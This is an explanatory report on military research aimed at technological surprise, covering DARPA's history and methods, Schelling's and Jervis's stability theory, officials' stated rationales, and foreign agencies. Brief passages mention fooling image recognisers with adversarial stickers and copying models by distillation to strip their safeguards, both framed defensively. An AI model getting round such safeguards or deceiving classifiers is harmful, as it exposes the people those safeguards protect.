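# Military AI research that aims at surprise: its strategic logic and its risks to stability

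## What are surprise-seeking military research programmes, and what is meant by stability?

Most military research improves weapons and equipment that armed forces already have. Some of it aims instead at surprise. Officials pick these projects because success would upset a rival's plans, and they go ahead even if a project is likely to fail. The best-known sponsor of such surprise-seeking programmes is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a part of the US Department of Defense that funds work on artificial intelligence (AI), biology, microelectronics, aircraft and much else. Its money helped to produce stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and the internet. Strategists have studied since the 1950s how new weapons change the chance of war, and many of their terms include the word "stability". Surprise-seeking research can affect stability because a breakthrough that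 makes one country safer can frighten another into doing something dangerous.

### Sputnik and the founding of ARPA

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The defence analyst Richard Van Atta writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that it had an enormous psychological and political effect, though in hindsight it was no great technical achievement. There was also good reason for alarm, because a country able to launch a satellite could build missiles to carry nuclear weapons to the continental United States. Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, later recalled the "profound shock" of realising that another nation might overtake America in technology. In an address on 13 November, which DARPA still quotes, President Dwight Eisenhower predicted discoveries more startling than nuclear fission and asked whether Americans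 would be the ones to make them.

On 7 February 1958 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) by directive. This was partly a response to Sputnik, but officials also saw a need to fund promising ideas that would take longer to develop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Eisenhower and his advisers had concluded that the existing system, in which the armed services ran their own research, had failed to respond to the Soviet threat. So they put the new agency outside the services, directly under the Secretary of Defense. It had no laboratories, and it did not have to work from the services' lists of what they needed.

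Accounts of ARPA's first tasks differ slightly. Van Atta lists space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, while the timeline in DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* gives solid rocket propellants as the third. ARPA soon lost its space work. The civilian agency NASA took over much of it, the armed services took back the rest, and about half of ARPA's staff left with the work. Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, thought this was lucky because it left room for everything the agency did afterwards. The work on test detection produced satellites that could spot nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and these helped the United States monitor the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Within five years, an agency founded out of fear of Soviet technology had built a tool of arms control. In 1962 ARPA also opened an office for computing research, whose first director, J. C.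 R. Licklider, wanted people to work with computers interactively. The office later funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA's programme managers invent their own research programmes. In 2016 the agency had about 100 managers and roughly 250 programmes running at once. The managers come from universities, companies and start-ups, usually for three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave every year. A manager with an idea has to persuade an office director and the head of the agency that it could make a large difference, but does not have to put it through peer review. The Congressional Research Service notes that DARPA managers often reject projects for lacking ambition. By contrast, managers at the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research, mostly inherit existing programmes and follow the rankings of expert panels.

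These programmes must pursue goals they may not reach. Eberhardt Rechtin, a former DARPA director, said that research involves unknowns and so can fail, and that a project with little risk of failure is really development. Van Atta distinguishes several kinds of risk a manager may take. Scientists may not understand the phenomenon, or may understand it but not know what it is good for. It may also be unclear what finding out would cost, or how adopting the result would change military operations. Some ideas first get a small grant, called a "seedling", to move them from what DARPA calls "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

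Outside organisations, which DARPA calls performers, then do the work under contract. In the 2020 fiscal year, companies did 62% of its research by value and universities 18%, with government laboratories and non-profits doing most of the rest. Congress lets the agency sign some agreements outside the normal procurement rules so that it can work with firms that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon.

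Before work begins, the manager sets milestones, which are results that the performers must show at given stages. One former manager explains in *The DARPA Model*, a collection of essays on the agency, that a programme continues only if the performers meet these milestones, and that otherwise the money goes to something else. Even a programme that meets them normally ends after three to five years, about long enough to find out whether the idea is feasible.

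Many of the agency's ideas do not succeed. In 2011 an experimental hypersonic aircraft, the Falcon HTV-2, lost large parts of its outer shell and exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight, and the programme ended that year. In the 1970s the agency funded research into using telepathy for spying. Rechtin cancelled a plan for a mechanical elephant to carry loads through the Vietnamese jungle, calling it a "damn fool" project, before it could attract Congress's attention.

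If the idea works, DARPA tries to hand it to the army, navy or air force, but the handover often runs into trouble. The agency's budget pays for basic research, applied research and the demonstration of new technology, but not for the later engineering that would turn a demonstration into something a service could safely buy. The services also hesitate because a disruptive capability, one that makes existing forces or plans much less useful, disrupts its owner too. The US Air Force at first resisted investing in stealth. Unmanned aircraft took more than a decade to come into use after DARPA decided it had proved the concept, and even then they needed backing from the Secretary of Defense's office. People in the field call this gap between demonstration and use the "valley of death". It is hard to say how many programmes cross it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the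 government for Congress, first complained about DARPA's record-keeping on handovers in 1974, and more recently still found the data too inconsistent for a reliable overall figure.

Ordinary weapons development starts from a military requirement and tries to remove technical risk as early as possible. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. GAO attributes some delays to programmes that begin with unproven technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes did so on a fast track that gives them about five years to finish. GAO advises starting programmes only with mature technology and developing immature technology separately, whereas DARPA starts programmes in order to develop immature technology.

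The two systems also differ greatly in size. DARPA received 3.3% of the Department of Defense's research and development money in fiscal year 2021. Its successes usually have to pass through the slower system before they reach troops in any number, so a rival may have years between hearing of a result and facing the weapon.

### What counts as a technological surprise

A technological surprise, broadly defined, is a new capability, or a new use of an old one, that a rival did not expect and is not prepared for. This definition includes many minor developments. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, calls a surprise strategic only if it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions and alters a strategic domain, and therefore requires a major response. Sputnik meets these criteria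 because Americans had assumed that the Soviet Union was technically backward, the launch opened space to military competition, and Washington reorganised its defence research in response.

The third condition depends partly on the victim. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept this, and say that policymakers to some extent choose whether a development is strategic. A government that overreacts can therefore turn a modest advance into a strategic event. It also matters who is surprised. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because they had been following the published work.

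Surprises also differ in where they come from. Sometimes the science is new. Until 1982, most scientists believed that anything infectious had to carry DNA or RNA. The discovery of prions, which are infectious proteins, contradicted this and eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. In other cases, people know that something is possible but misjudge when it will happen. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima had shown that such a bomb would work, but years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. Surprise can also come from a new use of technology that is already on sale. Manufacturers built small quadcopter drones for hobbyists and photographers, but soldiers in Ukraine used them to direct artillery and drop grenades, and armies had to rethink how they protect their troops.

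Langan Riekhof and Lin expect fewer surprises of the first kind because so much research is now public, and they worry more about unplanned uses and long-term effects. If they are right, an agency that wants to surprise its rivals may have more success combining known technologies than discovering new ones.

### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring too much harm in return. In the nuclear age it has come to rely mainly on the threat of retaliation, and the American economist Thomas Schelling saw that this made the survival of weapons more important than their number. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that America deterred a Soviet attack through its ability to destroy the Soviet Union even after being hit, and that the ability to destroy it was not enough by itself.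 The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. By this measure, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Schelling illustrates it with gunfighters in the Old West. A revolver allowed either man to kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so whoever drew first had the advantage and both had reason to be quick. The confrontation would have been stable if each could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, because neither would then gain by drawing first.

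Fear can lead to a fight even when nobody wants one. Schelling (1958) examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. The version in his book begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects *him* of being about to shoot, so each has a reason to fire in self-defence.

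Schelling gave this a simple mathematical form. Let peace be worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, with *h* below 1, so that both sides prefer peace. Now add a probability *P* that the other side will attack for no good reason, through madness or by mistake. A side that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. A side that waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A little algebra shows that waiting is better as long as

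*P* < 1 − *h*.

Schelling's example sets *h* at 0.5, so each side can tolerate up to an even chance that the other will attack irrationally. If *h* rises to 0.9, the limit drops to one in ten. Striking first has become more rewarding, so a level of suspicion that used to be harmless now leads to war, even though neither side has become more hostile.

A technological surprise differs from a surprise attack, but a new way of finding or destroying an enemy's missiles would raise *h*, and better protection for those missiles would lower it. Schelling concluded that there are "military capabilities we might prefer not to have", since a country can be safer if its rival sees that it cannot achieve surprise.

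In Schelling's basic model, two calculating players do not keep increasing each other's fear, although he expected them to and the burglar story suggests they would. Both hold back below the limit, and both attack once either *P* goes over it. Schelling got a spiral only by changing the assumptions, for instance by giving each side an imperfect warning system. A government that grows more worried then sets its system to react to weaker evidence. This causes more false alarms, which give the other government more to worry about, and it may adjust its own system in turn. The basic model also assumes that both sides know *P* and *h*, which is hard to justify when one of them is doing secret research.

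Arms-race stability is a different condition, in which neither side feels pressed to build new weapons because of what the other is building. The two kinds of stability need not go together, as another of Schelling's examples shows. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate convincingly, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Two rivals building missiles at the same pace may therefore become less tempted to strike in a crisis. Schelling thought the example too specialised to count as a strong argument for arms races, and it does not cover a race to make missiles more accurate, which would have the opposite effect.

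A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by the political scientist Robert Jervis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is a very good example of an unstable race. It concerns rival railways towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author argued that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built a line. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The author concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

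Such races can start between countries that both want only to be safe, because many of the steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure. This is the security dilemma in the article's title. Before the First World War, Britain regarded its navy as protection for an island that depended on trade, and saw the new German fleet as a threat of invasion. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, argued that Germany ran no corresponding risk, because no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel, whether or not they intended to. In his view, the strongest force behind the dilemma is the fear of being exploited. States that could survive an unpleasant surprise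 can wait to see what a rival does, and need not match its every weapon.

Expectations about what research will produce can cause that fear before a weapon exists. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, neither country had one, and the argument was largely about what would happen if the Soviet Union got it first. Jervis recounts that opponents believed the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A programme that its sponsor describes as purely defensive can cause the same fear. DARPA's Insect Allies programme paid for research on using insects to carry plant viruses that would alter crops already growing in the field. The agency said the aim was to protect the food supply from disease, drought or attack.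 In October 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers warned in the journal *Science* that the programme might be widely seen as an attempt to develop biological weapons, which an international treaty forbids. DARPA replied that the tests would take place inside secure greenhouses and that it was funding no open release, but a suspicious government would have had to take the agency's word for that.

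## What reasons do defence agencies give for seeking surprise?

DARPA repeats a one-sentence statement of its purpose in brochures, testimony and calls for proposals. The wording has changed over the years, mainly over whether the agency should only protect the United States from surprises or should also create them for others. The statement includes no reasons, but the officials who run American military research and ask Congress to pay for it give at least five, some much stronger than others.

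### DARPA's mission statements

In a 2004 overview, DARPA gave its mission as keeping the US military technologically superior and preventing surprise from harming national security. By May 2009, DARPA was saying on its *Strategic Vision* web page that its original mission after Sputnik had been to prevent surprise, and that it now also aimed to create surprise for America's adversaries. DARPA (2015) shortened this to "create or prevent strategic surprise" in a fact sheet. By late 2024 DARPA was using "create and prevent" on its website, and in 2026 it still did, but with "technological" in place of "strategic".

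An agency that only has to prevent surprise can follow foreign science, find out early what is possible and build defences. To create surprise, it has to keep a new capability secret or develop it faster than a rival can follow. Reviewers of proposals to DARPA consider whether a project would help to "create or prevent technological surprise", so a project that does only one of these, such as a purely defensive one, can pass.

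The evidence that DARPA slowly turned towards offence is poor. A few pages after its mission sentence of 2004, the agency added that it also created surprise for adversaries. Its accounts of its founding mission are inconsistent. In 2009 it said that the mission had been prevention alone, but in *Driving Technological Surprise* (2013) it said that it had set out in 1958 to do both. In *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request* (2018), Walker, then DARPA's director, traced the agency to Eisenhower's commitment that the United States would be the "initiator" of surprise.

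The Pentagon's formal directive on DARPA makes technological superiority the agency's main responsibility and does not include surprise in its mission. This is true of both the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5134.10* (1995) and its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013). The replacement took effect a month after DARPA published a strategy with "surprise" in its title.

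Officials also vary the wording to suit the occasion. In April 2026, DARPA's current director, Stephen Winchell, spoke to naval officers and academics of a commitment to "create technological surprise" and dominate future battlefields (Koenig, 2026, *DARPA director addresses U.S. Naval War College, Naval Postgraduate School alumni*). His official biography, DARPA's *Stephen Winchell*, also mentions preventing it. A change of policy would probably also show in the directive, the budget or the choice of programmes.

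Preventing surprise and creating it are hard to separate as aims. In its 2004 overview, DARPA divided military science into a "Near" side, where the armed services improve the systems they have, and a "Far" side, where researchers have radical ideas and little money. A new technology usually surprises people on the Near side, while a few on the Far side already knew that someone could build it. DARPA claims that it both prevents and creates surprise by developing Far-side ideas early. A foreign government watching one of these projects would have trouble telling which aim its sponsors were pursuing.

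### Insurance and options

Officials often present research as insurance against a rival's breakthrough. A government that learns what a technology can do only when an enemy uses it may need years to respond, and could lose a war in the meantime. Research done in advance shortens that delay. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said AI was a priority partly because an adversary might make an unexpected breakthrough, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024). By then about 70% of DARPA's programmes involved AI or autonomy in some way.

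Turek was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek also admitted to being less certain about the right technical approach than at any earlier point in a long career. Nobody knew how far training larger models on more data would take researchers. This doubt helps the case for insurance, because a sponsor who doesn't know which approach will work cannot rule out a rival finding it first.

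Research works as insurance against surprise only if the rival has a real chance of success, the research covers the right field, and commanders act on what the researchers learn. If DARPA is right that a few scientists saw each past surprise coming, governments have often had the knowledge and failed to use it.

Defensive research alone would meet most of this need. One of Turek's examples was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to protect AI systems from inputs designed to fool them. A carefully made sticker on a tank, for instance, might lead an image-recognition system to label it a school bus. GARD's researchers, some of them working with Google, developed defences and released tools that anyone could use. Releasing the tools gave up any chance of surprising a rival with them, but did not weaken the protection they offered. The argument for going beyond defensive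 research is strongest where no good defence exists, which supporters of the hydrogen bomb believed was the case in 1949.

Another argument for seeking surprise does not depend on any particular rival. If soldiers cannot say in advance what they will need, someone has to keep options open by developing things they have not asked for. In 2004 DARPA pointed out that it was the only research agency in the department without a specific operational mission, and described its job as supplying "technological options" to all the others. It cited a military reference book's claim that the aeroplane, the tank, radar, the jet engine and the atomic bomb did not begin with a request from the military.

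The best example in DARPA's documents concerns navigation. The agency funded research into finding one's position underwater and underground, where signals from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites do not reach. Officials later began to worry about how heavily American forces depended on GPS. By 2013 the research had a second use, because it was starting to produce alternatives to GPS, including very accurate motion sensors and ways to navigate by television signals or lightning.

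The agency can tolerate so much failure because it funds many programmes. If ten programmes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same idea and fail together, the chance is only 10%. The programmes therefore need to rely on different ideas, and the sponsor must be willing to stop those that are making no progress. The sponsor must also know when to persist. *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Zoldi, 2026) reports that Winchell has cited Corona, the early American spy satellites. Its first 13 flights either failed or carried no payload, but the fourteenth photographed the Soviet Union more clearly than five years of spy-plane flights had.

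An option is of little use if the armed forces cannot adopt it in time, so the long delay between demonstration and use weakens this argument more than it weakens the others. The argument also does not establish which options a government should fund. A government could fund only defensive ones, though it would then have fewer options.

Officials reason the same way about buying AI. At a hearing on 19 May 2026, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, said that the leading AI model changed every few months, so the department needed several suppliers and had gone from one to seven. The department had also declared the original supplier, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over what the military could do with the company's models.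 Senator Gary Peters objected that the department needed "everybody on the table" and should not brand one of the leading AI companies a risk. Michael answered that the department could not use a product whose terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management.

### Numbers and costs

American planners have long expected to face enemies with more troops or weapons near the battlefield. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up the difference. Walker began the 2018 version by admitting that the United States "can no longer be dominant across all scenarios". It therefore needed to be highly lethal in a few of them, and Walker added, "This lethality needs to be surprising to peer competitors." Surprise matters because an enemy who knows what is coming can disperse its forces, change its tactics or build a countermeasure, and so regain the advantage of larger numbers.

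The offset lasts only as long as the technological lead, and the lead must last through the years it takes to put a weapon into service. Walker cited the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as an example of fast delivery. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research began it in 2009, and DARPA set up a special office to speed it into use. Even so, Walker expected it to become operational in 2018, nine years after it began. In 2013 DARPA also doubted that any single new capability could give lasting superiority in modern war. It proposed combining several advances, such as electronic warfare, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles, so that a rival would have to counter all of them.

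By 2026 officials were trying to increase the number of weapons. Michael told the Senate about a return to "mass" through large quantities of simpler weapons, including cheap attack drones and containerised cruise missiles. Castelion, a young company, was developing hypersonic missiles to cost less than $500,000 each, while the department was paying roughly $50 million each. A government that fully trusted quality to offset quantity would have less reason to seek larger numbers. Some offsetting can also be defensive. Lasers that shoot down drones at a low cost per shot would reduce the value of an enemy's large drone fleet without threatening its territory, though they would not supply the lethality that Walker wanted.

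A related argument is that surprise can strain a rival's budget. In 2013 DARPA asked how innovation could push costs onto adversaries and away from the United States, and so strengthen deterrence. The idea is that a rival cannot ignore the problem a new capability creates. If countering the capability costs more than the capability did, the rival must either give up something else or accept the weakness. Walker proposed a variant that "imposes complexity on adversaries". The United States would use many smaller systems in changing combinations instead of a few large ships or aircraft that do everything, and an enemy would have to plan for every combination.

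Imposing costs on a rival works only if the rival feels compelled to respond and has no cheap way to do so. DARPA's own example from 2013 was a warning for the United States, which owned many of the costly, sophisticated systems that self-taught individuals could sometimes take on in cyberspace. Missile defence has a similar weakness, because decoys are a fairly cheap way to make the defender spend more. Michael wants Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys and multiple munitions.

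The cost argument also depends on the rival knowing about the capability, or at least suspecting it, because otherwise the rival would not spend money to counter it. This conflicts with the secrecy that Walker's offset argument seems to require. Defensive research can satisfy the cost argument on its own if each interceptor or software defence costs less than the attack it defeats.

### Superiority as a deterrent

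The most ambitious argument is that a large enough lead prevents war, because no rival would start a fight it was sure to lose. In *On Science and Technology Posture*, Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 May that the aim was a "decisive and overwhelming advantage in any domain of warfare". Walker had thought dominance everywhere was no longer possible. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Michael describes a goal and Walker a situation. But an agency that accepted Walker's premise would research a few well-chosen surprises, while one that adopted Michael's goal would seek a lead in everything that matters.

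Superiority deters only if the rival can see it and believes it would decide a war. It also has to last, or the United States must keep renewing it. In 2013, DARPA favoured renewal. It accepted that many new technologies would spread around the world, but argued that the time advantage from having them first could still be large enough to "make all the difference".

The American lead over China in AI is short. At a Senate hearing, Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind, and Michael gave the same figure. Major American weapons programmes are so slow that a lead of this size could be gained and lost many times before it affected a new aircraft or ship. Software reaches users faster. The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, gained 1.4 million users in five months, although many of them were using it to draft reports and correspondence.

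Copying shortens the lead further. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can extract what they want from the public models on which the Pentagon's systems depend, without breaking into the systems themselves. The method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

When Slotkin asked what would happen if China won the race, Michael started with distillation too, saying that Chinese developers copied American models cheaply and removed the safeguards, which could make the models usable as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. This is a good reason to protect American models but a weak reason to race ahead, because a better American model would also give Chinese developers a better copy. Michael made two other points that bear more directly on the race: the Communist Party can order Chinese companies to work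 on weapons, and China is willing to use AI for intelligence in ways the United States has not yet considered.

Deterrence by superiority, in Michael's sense, means aiming to prevail on any battlefield, so defensive research would not be enough for it. Such research could support a more modest form of deterrence, in which an attacker expects to fail. The officials also say little about how an overwhelming lead would look to a rival country. Slotkin came closest to addressing this. She wanted to win the race, but she compared AI with nuclear weapons, recalled that Washington had negotiated arms control with a Soviet Union it did not trust, and welcomed reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed limits on AI.

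### American research priorities in 2026

Michael inherited a list of 14 "critical technology areas" and cut it to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum and battlefield information technology, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic missiles. He told the Senate that the old list "did not prioritize anything". The department still funds work on the other subjects, including space and microelectronics. In his House statement, Michael said he chose the six for their near-term effect on the battlefield. He described the lasers and hypersonic missiles as "scaled", meaning cheap and plentiful.

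Michael also brought several organisations under one office, including DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit (which buys commercial technology), the Strategic Capabilities Office (where Winchell used to run the AI portfolio), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Office of Strategic Capital (which lends to companies). DARPA's reporting line changed less than some of the others. The 2013 directive had already placed DARPA under the Pentagon's research leadership, whereas the Defense Innovation Unit still reported directly to the Secretary of Defense in 2024.

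Michael defends the merger by arguing that scattered offices duplicated each other's work and failed to carry good ideas from prototype to production. A single official can now follow a company from its first small grant to a full contract. The merger is harder to reconcile with the argument from options, which depends on people with different hunches backing different projects. DARPA wrote in 2013 that "surprise rarely comes from groupthink". The merger's effect will depend largely on whether DARPA's managers can still start programmes that fit none of the six areas.

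Judging by budget requests, surprise seems to remain a priority, but requested funding for quantity has grown much faster. The president's request for DARPA in fiscal year 2027 is $5.04 billion, up from $4.32 billion. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other autonomous weapons, had gone from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael called DARPA the department's "engine of scientific discovery and technological surprise", but the examples in the House statement were a contest in emergency medicine, a contest for heavy-lift drones, and self-driving vehicles tested with the army. None of these would alarm a rival much, but DARPA also does classified work, which can't be judged from public testimony.

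Private companies lead in AI, which limits how much a government laboratory or agency can surprise anyone. Slotkin contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, which the government paid for and controlled. DARPA had already seen the same shift in microchips, where the Defense Department's share of the market fell from nearly 100% to about 1%. DARPA responded by trying to be the best user of technology that everyone can buy, and by adding specialised parts of its own.

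Winchell makes a similar argument about AI. According to Zoldi, DARPA works on things that the companies building the most advanced models cannot or will not do, rather than trying to compete with them. Examples include making AI a thousand times faster, cutting its power use, and proving mathematically that a model will behave as intended. Several of these would make AI more useful to everyone, including rivals if the results became public.

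### China

China's government has made the prevention argument in nearly the same words as DARPA. Its 2019 defence white paper warned that the country's military security faced risks from "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap with the leading armed forces, and added that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. The Chinese military uses this term, usually translated as "intelligentized" warfare, for a stage of war that follows mechanisation and the spread of computer networks. In this stage, AI would help to find targets, control uncrewed weapons and speed up command. Some Chinese officers expect combat eventually to move too fast for human commanders to follow.

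China's closest equivalent to DARPA is the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the party organ, chaired by Xi, that commands China's armed forces. A reorganisation in 2016 made it one of 15 bodies reporting directly to the Central Military Commission. It plans and guides defence research across the armed forces and encourages civilian institutions to contribute. This makes it more of a central planner than DARPA, whose managers invent their own programmes. It is also much less open about its projects and spending, so outsiders know China's reasons for seeking surprise mainly from political documents and officers' articles, which may not match what the laboratories do.

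Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the commission's director after the reorganisation, warned that a military that did not disrupt others would be disrupted itself. Chinese writers on disruptive technology often speak of overtaking on a bend. They mean that when technology changes direction, the leader's large investment in older technology loses value and the follower has a chance to pass. This holds only if the follower recognises the change in time and the leader does not. American officials have wanted better technology to offset smaller numbers, while Chinese writers have wanted new technology to offset America's advantage in existing technology.

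China also seeks an early lead. Its 2017 national AI plan called for a first-mover advantage and set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At the 2022 party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities and, in the same passage, for a stronger system of strategic deterrence. The party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan again called for such capabilities, and added the means to counter them.

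Chinese diplomats, however, told the United Nations in 2021 that states should not seek absolute military advantage through AI. The two positions are compatible if China wants only to catch up or gain a small lead. But an American planner could easily conclude that China wants the advantage for itself and would prefer that other states not have it.

### Russia, Europe and Japan

Russia founded its Advanced Research Foundation by law in 2012 to support defence research with a high risk of failure and the prospect of entirely new results, much as DARPA describes its own work. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who promoted it, presented it largely as a way to close the gap with Western military technology. Vladimir Putin claimed far more for AI in 2017, when he told students that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". The foundation's projects have included Marker,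 an uncrewed ground vehicle, and FEDOR, a humanoid robot that flew to the International Space Station in 2019. Its budget has been a small fraction of DARPA's, so it cannot fund nearly as wide a range of projects.

European governments mostly justify this research as insurance against surprise and as a way to become more independent. The French armed forces ministry set up a Defence Innovation Agency in 2018, and soon afterwards recruited science-fiction writers to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. Germany's defence and interior ministries founded an agency for high-risk cybersecurity research in 2020, partly so that the country would rely less on foreign technology. The European Union reserves between 4% and 8% of its defence research and development fund for disruptive technologies.

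Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency copied DARPA's methods for a civilian purpose. Britain also created UK Defence Innovation in 2025, with a protected annual budget of £400 million, to get new technology to the armed forces faster.

Japan's defence procurement agency opened the Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute in October 2024, with DARPA as one of its models. The institute brings in outside experts to manage projects and accepts that some will fail. Japan's government cites a worsening security situation and the need to adopt civilian advances before they change how wars are fought. It can hardly argue for dominance, because its official policy is to maintain only the forces Japan needs for self-defence.

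## Have AI programmes meant to surprise done so?

DARPA has funded AI research since the early 1960s, long enough to compare its promises with the results. Four programmes cover much of the range of that research. One, in the 1980s, aimed to give the army, navy and air force machines that could see, listen and reason. The other three are recent and deal with air combat, war planning and computer security. The same questions apply to each: what DARPA wanted, what its contractors built, how long they took, whether the armed forces use the result, and whether it surprised a rival.

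### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research, hoping to achieve machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed history of the effort. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, because an official thought a favourable account would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files, but they found many useful papers in former employees' garages and attics.

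DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, promised to apply a new generation of computers to "critical problems in defense". Better microchips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to fund this research broadly and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted that generals and members of Congress would pay for microchips and algorithms, so he insisted on promising each military service a machine.

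The army would get a driverless scout vehicle that could cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, planning its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when computers of the time managed 30 to 40 million. The air force would get an assistant that understood a pilot's spoken requests and gave advice on matters from navigation to tactics. The navy would get a battle-management system to work out what an enemy fleet was probably doing, suggest ways to strike it, simulate the results and draft the plan.

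Officials sold the programme to Congress partly as an answer to Japan's ambitious "Fifth Generation" computer project, announced in 1981. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track, but Cooper later admitted to using the Japanese threat "unabashedly". Warnings of a rival's coming breakthrough therefore need checking, since the people who give them may not believe them.

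The army's vehicle was the showpiece, a large white box on eight wheels built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across country on a route it had planned itself, and by that November it was averaging 14 km/h and steering round plastic dustbins. But it made errors when there was dirt on the road, low autumn sun or shadows from trees. The army showed little interest, and one officer complained that something so big, slow and white would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

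Part of the trouble was that DARPA hired Martin Marietta in August 1984, before the researchers who were supposed to supply better vision software got their contracts in 1985 or 1986. Meanwhile the agency kept adding demonstrations. The engineers made do with parts they could buy and tuned their software to pass the next test.

The pilot's assistant fared no better. Lockheed's version did very well in a demonstration in March 1988, after which DARPA told the air force to stop experimenting and turn it into a product for an existing aircraft. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an unqualified success, but Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who had worked on the assistant, thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

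Only the navy got much of what DARPA had promised. Developers worked in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, using the same data as the staff, and officers criticised each version. The navy got two systems that did useful planning and analysis. DARPA also added DART, a program that planned the movement of troops and supplies, and the military used it in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report that some people say DART alone justified everything the programme spent on AI, but they don't check this claim.

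The underlying research had mixed results. Work on speech recognition and on understanding written English met or beat its targets. Computer vision fell far short, as did the attempt to build a general-purpose expert system (software that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists). New computers showed that dividing a problem among thousands of processors worked. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA probably spent the money as well as any government research programme does, but that it never came close to connecting the pieces into an intelligent machine.

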